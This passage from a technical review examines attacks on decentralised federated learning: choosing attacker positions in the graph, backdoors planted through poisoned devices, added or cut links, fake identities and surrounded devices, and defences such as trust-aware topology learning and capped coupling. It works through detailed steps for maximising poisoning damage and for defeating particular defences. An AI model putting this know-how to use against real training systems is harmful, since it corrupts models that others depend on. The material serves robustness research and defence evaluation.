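Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, added a step in which each attacker may "hop" to the neighbour with the highest eigenvector centrality. An attacker may hop repeatedly, but the probability falls after each hop. Hops are rarer in graphs where degrees vary widely and a device's neighbours are often linked to one another.

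In the chain of six devices, the regions of devices 1 and 6 do not overlap, and neither do those of devices 2 and 5, so the original algorithm does not favour either pair. Moving the attackers one hop inward from each end takes them from devices 1 and 6 to devices 2 and 5. Another hop would move them to devices 3 and 4 and lose the gain.

In most of the experiments, 25 devices, five of them attackers, learned to classify images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each attacker kept its labels but shifted every pixel of its images in the direction that raised the loss. The graphs came from three families. Geometric graphs link devices that are close together on a map. Erdős–Rényi graphs link every pair with the same probability. Preferential-attachment graphs grow by linking new devices mainly to those that already have many links, which produces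 a few hubs.

In the 2025 experiments on sparse geometric graphs with similar data on every device, the honest devices' final accuracy was 20.6 per cent under MaxSpAN-FL, 19.9 per cent with hops, 21.4 per cent under random placement and 34.3 per cent when the attackers took the positions with the highest eigenvector centrality. By the end of training, spreading the attackers out had lowered accuracy much more than placing them by centrality, but only slightly more than placing them at random. Its larger advantage was speed, as accuracy reached its lowest point after about 60 rounds, a level that the other placements had not reached after 100.

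Piaseczny and colleagues add up the loss of accuracy over all rounds after the attack begins, which captures how fast the damage occurs as well as its final size. On geometric graphs, spreading the attackers out caused 17 and 22 per cent more loss than random placement at two of the three densities tested, and 2 per cent less at the third. The largest gains they report over the next-best placement are 66.5 per cent in the 2023 paper and 678.6 per cent in the 2025 paper, the latter with two attackers among 25 devices. These gains are relative, so they can be very large when the next-best placement does little harm.

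Results on the other graphs were less favourable. Position hardly mattered on Erdős–Rényi graphs, where devices have similar degrees and short paths between them. On sparse preferential-attachment graphs, eigenvector centrality was the best guide by a small margin, and at medium density random placement beat every strategy. Placement also mattered less when each device held only three of the ten classes.

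Choosing positions in advance helps the attacker less if the graph later changes. When devices and links failed after the attacker chose them, MaxSpAN-FL still did the most damage on geometric graphs, but its advantage shrank as failures increased. On preferential-attachment graphs, random placement produced the lowest final accuracy at every failure rate except the lowest.

Piaseczny and colleagues also argue mathematically against eigenvector centrality. They derive a lower bound on how far an attack moves the models. The bound includes a term that grows with the attackers' centrality, minus a term for changes in the honest devices' gradients, so choosing the most central attackers need not maximise the bound. This is weak support, because an attack may do far more damage than a lower bound guarantees. The proof also assumes an undirected graph in which all devices have the same degree.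 In a connected graph of this kind, every device has the same eigenvector centrality, so the measure cannot distinguish good positions from bad ones.

The experiments on geometric graphs are better evidence. Eigenvector centrality probably does badly there because a high score depends on having high-scoring neighbours, so the top five devices tend to cluster in one dense part of the graph.

### Central placement and backdoors

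Centrality has worked better in tests of backdoors on graphs with hubs or long-distance links. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) trained 60 devices to recognise handwritten digits. Their main graph was a small-world one, which combines tightly linked local groups with a few long-distance links. Three of the devices (5 per cent) were malicious. Each put a trigger on half of its training images, gave those images the target label, and multiplied its updates by ten before sending them.

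The researchers compared placing the poisoned devices at random with choosing them by degree, PageRank, effective network size or clustering coefficient. Effective network size is the number of a device's neighbours, reduced when those neighbours are linked to each other, so it is higher for devices that connect separate groups. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a device's neighbours that are linked to each other.

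When the models had reached 90 or 93 per cent accuracy on clean data, placement by degree, PageRank or effective network size was generally about twice as successful as random placement. By 97 per cent accuracy the backdoor worked well under every strategy. Good positions therefore gained time, which matters if the devices stop training as soon as accuracy is acceptable. In a test with CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, placement also mainly affected how soon the backdoor took hold. (Lost messages between devices gave the attacker a further advantage early in training.)

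Syros and colleagues conclude that scale-free (preferential-attachment) graphs are the most vulnerable because an attacker can take over the hubs. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of hubs, because the scale-free graph also gave the attackers many more links. Its devices had an average of 19 neighbours, compared with 12 in the small-world graph and between five and six in the Erdős–Rényi graph.

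They also tested an attacker who could see only a fifth of the network, a group of devices within three links of a random starting point. The attacker chose the devices with the highest PageRank inside this group. At the end of training, the backdoor worked on 98 per cent of triggered images, compared with 99 per cent when the attacker could see the whole graph. Random placement also succeeded by that stage, so the small difference does not show that knowledge of the graph is useless. Earlier in training, when the devices had similar data, the attacker with the full view did consistently better.

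### Optimising the whole set of positions

Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, score the whole set of attackers together, since separate scores for each device cannot show whether two attackers would reach the same neighbours. They argue that earlier evaluations paid too little attention to placement. Of seven earlier papers in their comparison, one used a fully linked network, where position does not matter. The other six mostly placed attackers at random or by hand, and one took the last devices in the numbering. Only one of the six deliberately chose high-degree devices, and only on scale-free graphs. A defence tested in this way may look strong because the attackers were in poor positions.

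Their attacker knows the graph and controls m devices for T rounds. The aim is to maximise the average distance between the models that honest devices have after the attack and those they would have had without it. Testing every possible set by training is impractical, since there are more than two million ways to choose five devices from 50. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore use a score that needs only the mixing matrix E, which they call Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI):

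BPI = (1/h) Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ (Eᵗ)ᵢⱼ

Here t runs from 1 to T, i runs over the h honest devices and j over the attackers. The entry (Eᵗ)ᵢⱼ is the total weight that reaches device i from device j along all routes after t rounds of averaging.

Rearranging the score shows how it combines centrality and spread. Each column of E and of its powers sums to one, so BPI also equals

(1/h) Σₜ [ m − Σⱼ Σₖ (Eᵗ)ⱼₖ ]

where j and k both run over the attackers. The best set is the one that returns the least weight to the attackers. Terms with j = k are small for devices that quickly pass their weight on, such as hubs. Terms with j ≠ k are small for attackers that are far apart.

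The search algorithm Greedy-BPI builds a set of attackers by repeatedly adding the device that raises the score most. Swap-BPI starts from the greedy result and swaps one attacker for one honest device at a time until no swap raises the score. Neither is certain to find the best set, but on all six graph families in the experiments they found sets that scored at the top of the range for 5,000 random placements.

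The main experiments used 50 devices, five of them attackers, and 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. The devices had similar data and used Metropolis–Hastings weights. Devices had about four or five neighbours on average in every graph, so density explains little of the difference between graphs. In one attack, the attackers added the same large vector to every model they sent. The more damaging of the two BPI placements lowered accuracy by 20.5 to 21.3 percentage points across the graph families, while random placement lowered it by 13.1 to 19.8.

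The other attack was a backdoor. Each attacker put a small white square on a fifth of its images and labelled those images 0. The table gives the average success rate on honest devices, in per cent, over five runs.

| Graph | Random | Degree | Eigenvector | MaxSpAN-FL | Swap-BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully linked groups | 38.6 | 37.0 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly (ten groups, more links between them) | 41.4 | 39.1 | 32.6 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
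| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities with uneven degrees | 27.2 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Small core and large periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
| Geometric | 32.3 | 29.3 | 14.7 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

Degree is a good guide to placement where a few devices have many more links than the rest, but spread is a better one where degrees are similar and the graph consists of separate regions. This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the earlier studies, which used different graphs. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On the community graphs, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for MaxSpAN-FL extends almost 23 points either side of the average. The gap between random placement and Swap-BPI on the core–periphery graphs, however, is much larger than the uncertainty.

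Gabrielli and Tolomei then repeated an earlier evaluation of BALANCE, a defence in which each device accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own. In the earlier evaluation, with four attackers among 20 devices, the backdoor worked on 39.2 per cent of triggered images on an Erdős–Rényi graph and 16.0 per cent on a ring. Moving the four attackers to positions chosen by Swap-BPI raised these figures to 99.8 and 82.4 per cent. The acceptance limit was loose in this test, starting at 1.5 times the size of the device's own model and ending at about 0.9 times that size, so a model with a backdoor could easily fall within it.

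### Results that carry over to poisoned data

Most of these attackers do more than train on false data, which makes the results harder to apply to poisoned devices.

Piaseczny and colleagues study attackers that ignore every model their neighbours send. In the three-device chain, suppose device 1 has a label one unit too high and the devices use plain averaging with a step size of 0.01. If device 1 follows the protocol, devices 2 and 3 each have an error of about a third of a unit. If it ignores its neighbours, their errors are 0.91 and 0.86, because nothing corrects its model and it keeps pulling the others towards it. The comparison of placements may still hold for devices that follow the protocol with poisoned data, but the size of the damage does not carry over.

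In the main experiments of Syros and colleagues, attackers enlarge their updates tenfold, which has a similar effect. If updates are otherwise similar in size, three attackers among 60 devices supply 34 per cent of the total movement (30 of 87 units) instead of 5 per cent. In one test on CIFAR-10, a single attacker among 30 devices succeeded without enlarging its updates, even though only 0.5 per cent of its images had the trigger. Poisoned data can therefore be enough to plant a backdoor, but the researchers used only PageRank placement in this test, so they did not test whether position mattered.

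The backdoor experiments of Gabrielli and Tolomei come closest to pure data poisoning. Their attackers train as honest devices do and send their models without scaling them up. They depart from the protocol only by ignoring models from other attackers. This may slightly disadvantage clustered placements, since neighbouring attackers cannot reinforce one another's backdoors, but it is unlikely to explain the rise from 17 to 61 per cent on the core–periphery graphs. By contrast, the attack that adds a vector to every model requires Byzantine devices.

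A study with no attacker found a similar pattern. Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*, gave one device data unlike the others' and measured how well the other devices learned from that data over 40 rounds. On scale-free graphs with 33 devices, the unusual data had less influence when placed on the device with the second-, third- or fourth-highest degree than on the device with the highest. Its influence also spread poorly between loosely connected communities.

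Sakarvadia and colleagues wanted such data to spread, and found that it spread better when devices gave more weight to neighbours with high degree or betweenness. The same weighting would presumably help an attacker whose poisoned data is on a hub.

Position can therefore matter for devices that hold poisoned data but follow the protocol, at least for backdoors during short training runs. None of these studies tested how placement affects ordinary label flipping by such devices.

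### When position stops mattering under averaging

Peng and colleagues prove that, under plain averaging, the graph does not affect the limit on the long-run error from poisoned labels. The placement results come from different conditions, so they do not contradict this.

One difference is the length of training. In the three-device chain with Metropolis–Hastings weights, the BPI score after one round is 0.33 for an attacker in the middle and 0.17 for an attacker at one end. After 30 rounds the scores are 10.0 and 9.5. The gap never exceeds 0.5, while both scores keep growing by about 1/3 per round. On any connected graph, the score eventually grows by m/n per round regardless of the attacker's position. An early advantage can still decide the result of a short run, and measuring only at the end would miss it. *DICE* (2025), a framework for tracing the influence of one device's data on others,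 makes a similar criticism of methods that compare losses only after training.

Another difference is how much devices learn between exchanges. The proof by Peng and colleagues uses one gradient step per exchange, with a smaller step size for longer runs. A direct calculation for the chain shows that with a fixed step size, the poisoned device's position still matters however long training lasts. The table gives the final total shift in the two honest devices when one device's label is one unit too high.

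| Step size | Error at device 1 (end) | Error at device 2 (middle) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Large steps pull each honest device back towards its own data, which keeps errors closer to their source. Devices made a full pass over their data between exchanges in the experiments of Gabrielli and Tolomei, and five passes in those of Sakarvadia and colleagues. Both are more like a large step than a small one.

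A device's influence also depends on the mixing weights. The proof requires a doubly stochastic matrix, which gives every device the same influence in the long run. If each device in the chain instead takes an equal-weight average of its own model and its neighbours', the long-run weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A one-unit label error then shifts the shared model by 0.43 if it is at the middle device and by 0.29 if it is at an end, even with very small steps. Equal-weight averaging, one of the rules tested by Sakarvadia and colleagues, gives hubs lasting extra influence that Metropolis–Hastings weights would remove.

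Robust aggregators change which positions are best for the attacker. The protection from rules such as trimmed mean depends on the local contamination rate, so surrounding one honest device can do more damage than spreading out. In the chain of six, poisoning devices 2 and 4 gives the attacker two of the three models that device 3 combines, while poisoning 2 and 5 gives the attacker no majority in any neighbourhood. A device that bridges two groups can also be a good target, as in the line-graph experiments of Peng and colleagues. Positions that do the most damage under averaging may therefore be a poor test of a robust aggregator.

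## Added, cut and reweighted links

An attacker who can change the links depends less on where the poisoned devices sit, because a new link can carry their influence to any device. Suppose device 1 in the three-device chain is poisoned, with a label one unit too high. The table gives the final shift in each device's parameter at α = 1 after one change to the graph, calculated from the same equations as before.

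| Change to the graph | Device 1 (poisoned) | Device 2 (honest) | Device 3 (honest) | Honest devices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Add link 1–3 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Cut link 2–3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Raise weight of 1–2 to 10 | 0.434 | 0.377 | 0.189 | 0.566 |
| Raise weight of 2–3 to 10 | 0.604 | 0.208 | 0.189 | 0.396 |

Adding the link 1–3 doubles the attacker's leverage over device 3 and doesn't change its leverage over device 2. Cutting the link 2–3 instead removes the attacker's influence on device 3, but device 2 loses its only honest neighbour and its shift rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The combined shift of the honest devices falls, so this cut helps only an attacker whose target is device 2.

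Making the link 1–2 ten times as strong does the most damage of any change in the table. Strengthening it further adds little, because a strong link also pulls device 1 towards device 2. The shifts stay below 0.4 at device 2 and 0.2 at device 3, however large the weight.

Every row still sums to one, and the earlier limit for any honest device, half the label error, holds no matter how the attacker arranges the links.

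### How much one link can change

A general formula gives the effect of any single link. Let M be the leverage matrix and w the trained parameters before the attack on the graph. If the attacker adds weight a to the link between devices i and j, the parameter of device k changes by

−αa(wᵢ − wⱼ)(Mₖᵢ − Mₖⱼ) / (1 + αar), with r = Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for updating the inverse of a matrix, applied to the coupled system. A negative value of *a* weakens or cuts a link.

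A new link between devices that already agree has no effect, because the factor wᵢ − wⱼ is zero. An attacker gains most by joining devices whose models are far apart. The link also has no effect on any device k on which both ends have the same leverage, because Mₖᵢ − Mₖⱼ is then zero. This is why the link 1–3 does not affect device 2. As *a* grows, the effect approaches a fixed limit, whereas a poisoned label in a regression problem can do unlimited damage.

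If all the labels are correct, changing links also cannot push a trained parameter in the chain outside the labels' range, because each parameter is a weighted average of the labels. This limit gives little protection when honest devices have very different data.

In decentralised gradient descent, by contrast, doubly stochastic weights and very small steps give the same shared model on every connected graph, so device 1's error shifts all three devices by 1/3 whichever links the attacker adds or strengthens. The attacker can change this only by cutting links so that the network splits. If the attacker cuts the link 2–3, device 1's error shifts device 2 by 1/2 and does not affect device 3.

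The Metropolis–Hastings weight of a link depends on the larger of the neighbour counts at its two ends, so the weights stay doubly stochastic only if devices report these counts truthfully. Suppose a poisoned hub has 20 neighbours, each with no other link. Every link should then have weight 1/21, which gives the hub 5 per cent of the long-run influence over the shared model. If the hub claims to have only one neighbour, each of its neighbours gives it a weight of 1/2 instead. Even if the hub still averages with the correct weights and sends its true models, its long-run influence rises to 34 per cent (21/61).

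### A false link between honest devices

Links can do harm without any poisoned data. Take two honest devices whose true values, and labels, are 0 and 10. Trained separately, both are exactly right. If an attacker links them with weight 1 at α = 1, they minimise

w₁² + (10 − w₂)² + (w₁ − w₂)²

and learn 3.3 and 6.7. To the first device, the second is indistinguishable from a neighbour with a true value of 0 and a label poisoned by 10 units. With stronger coupling both parameters approach 5.

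In the 2024 analysis of clusters by Jung, a good graph has many heavy links inside each cluster and few, light links between clusters. His bound on the disagreement inside a cluster C, measured as the summed squared distances of its members' parameters from their average, is

[ ε + 2α|∂C|(‖w̄‖² + R²) ] / (αλ₂(C))

Here w̄ is a parameter vector that suits the whole cluster, and ε is an upper limit on the members' total loss if they all use it. |∂C| is the total weight of the links that leave the cluster, R limits the size of the parameters outside the cluster, and λ₂(C) measures how well connected the cluster is internally. Adding a false link to another cluster increases |∂C|, and cutting links inside the cluster reduces λ₂(C).

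The bound can be much larger than the actual damage, as an example with four devices shows. The devices form two linked pairs, one with label 0 and the other with label 10. At α = 1, with no link between the pairs, every device learns its true value. One false link of weight 1 joins the pairs into a chain and changes the parameters to 1.4, 2.9, 7.1 and 8.6. The disagreement inside the first pair rises from 0 to 1.0, while the bound is about 73.

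The bound does not cover the larger error, which is the rise in the pair's average from 0 to 2.1. A defender who relied on the bound might strengthen the links inside the pairs. Making them ten times as heavy reduces the disagreement to 0.03 but raises the average to 2.4, because the device at the end of the false link then has more influence on its partner.

A single false link does less harm to larger clusters. If each cluster has m devices linked so tightly that they share one model, a false link of weight 1 shifts each cluster by 10/(m + 2), which is 2.5 for pairs and 0.8 for clusters of ten. An attacker can offset the benefit of larger clusters by adding more false links.

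### Cutting devices off

Cutting a link can prevent honest devices from using each other's data. Cutting the link 2–3 leaves device 3 to train alone. With noisy labels and α = 1, this benefits device 3 only if device 1's label error is above the 5.8σ calculated earlier.

The eigenvalue λ₂ puts a lower limit on the work needed to split a network. To separate s devices from the other n − s, the attacker must cut links with a total weight of at least

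λ₂ · s(n − s)/n

The proof assigns the parameter 1 to the s devices and 0 to the rest, so the coupling penalty without the factor α equals the total weight of the links between the two groups. The penalty is also at least λ₂ times the sum of the parameters' squared distances from their mean, and that sum is s(n − s)/n. In a long chain, λ₂ is close to zero and cutting one link splits the chain in two. If ten devices are all linked to one another with weight 1, λ₂ is 10 and splitting them into two groups of five requires cutting 25 links.

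Two devices that exchange models may not be directly connected on the network. In the peer-to-peer system built by Syros and colleagues, a device publishes its updates to a channel and other devices relay them to the subscribers. An attacker could therefore cut the link between a publisher and a subscriber by interfering with a relay, without controlling the device at either end.

The experiment by Syros and colleagues on missed updates is only indirect evidence about such attacks, because the links failed at random, although the paper's list of contributions refers to failures caused by the attacker. In their main small-world network, again with three malicious devices, they made 0, 2, 4 or 6 of each device's links fail. Missed updates generally helped the backdoor when it was measured at the point where the models reached 80 or 90 per cent accuracy on clean data, but not at 95 or 97 per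 cent. They may have helped by slowing ordinary learning, which would give the backdoor more rounds to spread before the models reached a given accuracy.

Chosen cuts can do far more damage than random ones. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who blocks messages between devices and a central server. The aim is to make the shared model fail on one class, so the attacker looks for the devices that teach the model that class:

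1. The attacker joins the training as an ordinary participant and so receives the shared model in every round.
2. After each round, it measures how much the model's loss on the target class has fallen.
3. It credits that improvement to every device that took part in the round. Encryption hides the updates, but not who sent them.
4. After 30 rounds, it begins to block the devices with the highest average credit.

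In each test, 15 devices had examples of the target class, out of 60 for DBPedia (short encyclopedia texts) and Fashion-MNIST, and 100 for the handwritten digits. The table gives the final percentage accuracy on the target class when the attacker could see only encrypted traffic.

| Data | No attack | 5 random devices blocked | 5 chosen devices blocked | 15 random devices blocked | 15 chosen devices blocked |
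|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 53 | 54 | 6 | 45 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55 | 53 | 38 | 50 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | 80 | 82 | 78 | 82 | 71 |

Average accuracy over all classes fell by only about one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test could miss the attack. The result was weaker on digits because by round 30 the attacker had correctly identified fewer than 5 relevant devices, compared with about 10 of the 15 on DBPedia.

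Blocking also adds to the effect of poisoning. In a test on digits where the attacker could read the updates and the server limited their size, blocking seven devices lowered accuracy on the target class from 80 to 59 per cent. Seven devices sending poisoned updates lowered it to 66 per cent, and both attacks together lowered it to 40 per cent.

These figures do not carry over directly to a graph. With a server, each device has one channel to the rest of the network, so the attacker only has to block that channel. On a graph, what a device has learned can travel through any of its neighbours, so the attacker has to cut all the device's links or find a bottleneck. But the defence that Severi and colleagues propose depends on the server, which finds the most helpful devices the same way the attacker does and selects them twice as often. A decentralised network has no participant that selects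 devices for everyone.

An attacker can also try to isolate honest devices without changing their links. *User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposed an attack that relies entirely on crafted updates, which makes the attackers Byzantine. Each malicious device collects its neighbours' models and trains a graph neural network (a neural network that processes linked items) to misrepresent the correlations between them. It then uses the distorted correlations to build an update meant to raise the honest devices' loss while staying within set limits on distance and angle from other updates. The researchers describe the honest devices as isolated because their contributions lose influence.

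The main tests had 40 honest devices and five or ten malicious ones. With ten malicious devices, the average training loss rose from 3 to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 31 on photographs of house numbers. The abstract reports a 49.5 per cent reduction in test accuracy, but the results show that this is relative to an earlier attack, not to training without an attack.

The graph affected accuracy under attack, which was 21.3 per cent lower on a ring than on a grid for handwritten digits, 5.7 per cent lower for CIFAR-10 and 11.7 per cent lower for the house numbers. Li and colleagues attribute this to a ring having fewer alternative sources. A single malicious neighbour gives a local contamination rate of 1/3 on a ring and 1/5 for a device with four neighbours on a grid.

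### Fake identities and surrounded devices

If anyone can join the network, an attacker can add devices as well as links. In a Sybil attack, a single participant poses as many. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) treats this as a way to amplify poisoning rather than a form of poisoning.

Suppose the attacker in the three-device chain registers copies of device 1, each linked to device 2 and with a label one unit too high. The table gives the results at α = 1.

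| Poisoned identities | Local contamination rate | Shift in device 2 | Shift in device 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5/6 | 0.77 | 0.38 |

Ten identities shift device 2 twice as far as one link with ten times the weight does. Each identity brings another false label, so the total shift is no longer one unit and an honest device can move by more than half the error. Two identities are enough to make up half of device 2's neighbourhood, and at that point no robust aggregator can guarantee protection.

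The attacker can also surround a victim so that all its neighbours are malicious, which is called an eclipse attack in peer-to-peer networks. If the attacker registers three identities and also cuts the link 2–3, device 2 shifts by 0.60 instead of 0.50. Under squared coupling the extra damage is modest because device 2 still has its own data. A surrounded device that uses a filter is worse off because it has no honest neighbour's model to compare with the false ones.

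Syros and colleagues assume that an attacker could add malicious devices by registering them, as has happened in many peer-to-peer systems. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a related attack on a system with a server, in which one malicious client creates the extra participants. According to that paper, earlier Sybil attacks often required clients to share data, which is resource-intensive and impractical where data are private.

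*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes keeping fake participants out with a registry of approved identities and an aggregator that discards updates from anyone else. In the paper's threat model, fake participants can send identical updates, but they can also add small differences to hide the resemblance or train on realistic data with inverted labels, so comparing updates is not enough to detect them. However, a registry needs someone to run it, and it does not stop approved members from poisoning their own data.

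Reputation is an alternative for open networks. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), participants vote on whether to accept a new model, and each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's record of useful contributions. New identities start with a reputation of 0.5. The paper reports better decisions than under three other schemes, one of which makes every new identity spend five seconds of processor time on a puzzle. One processor could solve the puzzles for 1,000 identities in less than an hour and a half. Reputation reduces the influence of each fake identity, but newcomers' votes still count, so enough fake identities could outvote the established members.

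### When data decide the links

The attacks so far change the graph from outside, but if the network builds its graph from data, poisoned data can change the links without any interference in communication. Jung lists several ways to decide which devices to link. Weather stations could be linked by location, which does not depend on their readings. Other methods use the data, including statistical tests of whether two datasets have the same distribution, estimates of how far two distributions differ, and distances between numerical summaries of each dataset.

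Suppose a rule links any two of the three devices whose labels differ by at most 2. Devices 2 and 3 have label 0, all links have weight 1 and α is 1. If the attacker raises device 1's label from 0 to 2, all three devices stay linked and each honest device shifts by 0.5. If the attacker raises it to 2.1, device 1 loses both links and the honest devices do not shift. The rule limits the damage, but an attacker who knows the rule can do the most damage by choosing the largest label that keeps the links.

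Losing links harms device 1 if its owner is a victim of the attack. With a label of 2 and both links, its parameter is wrong by 1.0 because its neighbours partly correct it, but with a label of 2.1 and no links, it is wrong by the full 2.1. An intruder can therefore use a large enough error to cut a hospital off from the hospitals that would have helped correct its model.

Poisoned data can also add links. If device 1's true value is 10, the rule should keep it apart from the others, but a false label of 2 links it to both and shifts each by 0.5. A false label can also connect honest devices that should be separate. Suppose devices 2 and 3 have labels 0 and 3, which are too far apart for a link. A label of 1.5 at device 1 is close enough to both to connect them through device 1, and their parameters become 0.75 and 2.25. The false label might look less suspicious than either honest one because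 it lies between them.

Which attacks can alter the graph depends on the summary that devices compare. If they compare only features, label flipping leaves every link in place, so the rule gives no protection against it, and the same is true of clean-label attacks if they compare only labels. Each device must compute its own summary because the raw data stay private. A poisoned device therefore reports an accurate summary of false data, while a Byzantine device can report any summary.

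### Trust in reports about links

Phones and vehicles move, so their links change during training and devices may have to rely on what others report about the network. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) presents DMTT, a method designed for this setting that addresses attackers who both send false models and lie about links.

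They cite a theoretical limit on what honest devices can learn about the graph. Even a weak form of network discovery with k Byzantine devices requires a graph that remains connected after the removal of any k devices, and a strong form requires one that remains connected after the removal of any 2k. The three-device chain fails the weaker test for k = 1. Device 1 knows only what device 2 tells it about device 3, and has no second route by which to check. DMTT therefore does not try to reconstruct the whole graph. Each device observes its own links directly and assigns a level of confidence to reports about others:

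1. Devices sign their reports that a link has appeared or disappeared. The recipient gives a report more weight if it trusts the sender and the report has passed through few intermediaries.
2. The recipient accepts a new link only if the weighted reports in favour sufficiently outweigh those against and come from several separate witnesses.
3. Confirmed reports raise a sender's trust score, and contradicted reports lower it. A short or inconsistent record also reduces the score.
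4. Before using a neighbour's model, the device runs it on its own data. It rejects the model if it performs much worse than its own, if its parameters are too large, or if the sender's trust score is too low.
5. It averages its own model with those of the best remaining neighbours, at most five in the experiments.

The main theorem assumes perfect screening, meaning that every Byzantine device has zero weight, and shows that the method then converges like ordinary decentralised training among compatible honest devices. It does not prove that the checks will achieve perfect screening. A second result allows for screening errors, but its bound on the damage grows in proportion to 1/η² as the step size η shrinks, so smaller steps do not help. Both results also assume doubly stochastic weights, and Vaishnav and colleagues leave for future work the asymmetric weights that trust scores naturally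 produce.

DMTT was tested mainly in simulation, with 100 moving devices that learned to recognise physical activities from sensor data. Between 10 and 80 per cent of the devices were Byzantine. These sent models with heavy random noise and listed only one another as neighbours. An honest device can detect the false list immediately, because the list omits it even though it has just exchanged messages with the sender. With 30 per cent Byzantine devices, the average trust score rose to 0.99 for honest neighbours and fell to 0.01 for Byzantine ones. No Byzantine model received any weight in any run.

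Plain averaging never exceeded 22 per cent accuracy on the first dataset, where guessing would give 17. DMTT reached 96.0 per cent when 10 per cent of devices were Byzantine and 93.6 per cent when 30 per cent were, compared with about 92 per cent for devices training alone. Vaishnav and colleagues claim that DMTT matches or beats training alone at every level of attack, but in their own results for this dataset it scored lower when 40 to 60 per cent of devices were Byzantine (88.0 to 90.7 per cent, against about 92) and when 80 per cent were (90.8 against 92.7). On the second dataset they report an advantage for DMTT at every level.

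The attack was easy to detect. A more careful liar would list every device it communicates with and invent links elsewhere, which would pass the check that caught the liars here. The noise was also so heavy that the limit on parameter size alone may have excluded the false models, and the experiments do not separate the limit's effect from that of the trust scores. DMTT also assumes a fixed set of identities, so it does not defend against an attacker who abandons a distrusted identity and registers a new one.

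A poisoned device would report its links truthfully and earn a high trust score, so only the check on its model could exclude it. That check would probably catch a device that had flipped most of its labels, because its model would do badly on honest data. A model with a backdoor does well on such data and could pass. The check can also exclude an honest device whose data are unusual, leaving it with fewer neighbours even though nobody has attacked its links.

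## Coupling that caps each neighbour's pull

Screening out suspicious neighbours can cost a device some honest ones. A device can instead keep every neighbour and limit how hard each can pull, which takes only a change in the coupling penalty. Suppose device 1 in the three-device chain has the false label M and the honest devices have label 0. With absolute differences in place of squared ones, the devices minimise

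(M − w₁)² + w₂² + w₃² + α|w₁ − w₂| + α|w₂ − w₃|

Under squared coupling, the pull along the link 1–2 is 2α(w₁ − w₂), which grows with the disagreement. Under the coupling α|w₁ − w₂|, the pull is α however far w₁ is above w₂. Device 1 settles where this pull balances the pull of its own data, so 2(M − w₁) = α and w₁ = M − α/2. The same link pulls device 2 upwards with strength α, and device 2 passes half of that on to device 3. Both settle at the same value c, where the pulls of their own data add up to α, so 2c + 2c = α and c = α/4.

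The honest devices' result no longer depends on M. Raising α lowers w₁ and raises the other two until all three equal M/3 at α = 4M/3. They stay at that value for larger α, and it is the same value they reach under very strong squared coupling. The table compares the two penalties at α = 1. These figures and the others for the chain below are direct calculations, not published results.

| Label of device 1 | Squared: device 2 | Squared: device 3 | Absolute: devices 2 and 3 |
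|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 1.125 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.25 |

The same value of α can differ in strength. In the absolute penalty, α is in the units of the labels, so a cap of 1 is tight for labels in the hundreds and loose for labels near zero.

The cap also limits how much neighbours can correct a poisoned device, so a hospital whose records an intruder has altered gets much less correction under the absolute penalty than under the squared one. With M = 9, device 1 ends at 8.5 under the absolute penalty and at 5.6 under the squared one.

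Unlike squared coupling, the absolute penalty also limits the influence of a Byzantine device. If device 1 ignores its neighbours and sends them enormous numbers, devices 2 and 3 still settle at α/4. But such a device doesn't move toward its neighbours however large α is, so the shift is no longer capped at M/3. At α = 20 and M = 9, a poisoned device shifts the honest devices by 3 and a Byzantine one by 5.

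### More links instead of bigger lies

When the honest devices' equations are added up, the pulls between honest devices cancel, and each link to a poisoned device contributes at most α. The honest parameters can therefore differ from the honest labels by a combined total of at most α/2 for each such link. A device with k poisoned neighbours and no honest ones can move by kα/2, so the number of links limits the attacker's influence, as the size of the lie does under squared coupling.

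An attack that reverses a pull can change the result by twice as much. If the attacker changes device 1's label from its true value of −9 to 9, devices 2 and 3 move from −0.25 to 0.25.

An attacker can gain links by creating fake identities. In the next table, each fake identity has label 9 and a link to device 2, and α is 1.

| Poisoned identities | Absolute: device 2 | Absolute: device 3 | Squared: device 2 | Squared: device 3 |
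|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 6.92 | 3.46 |

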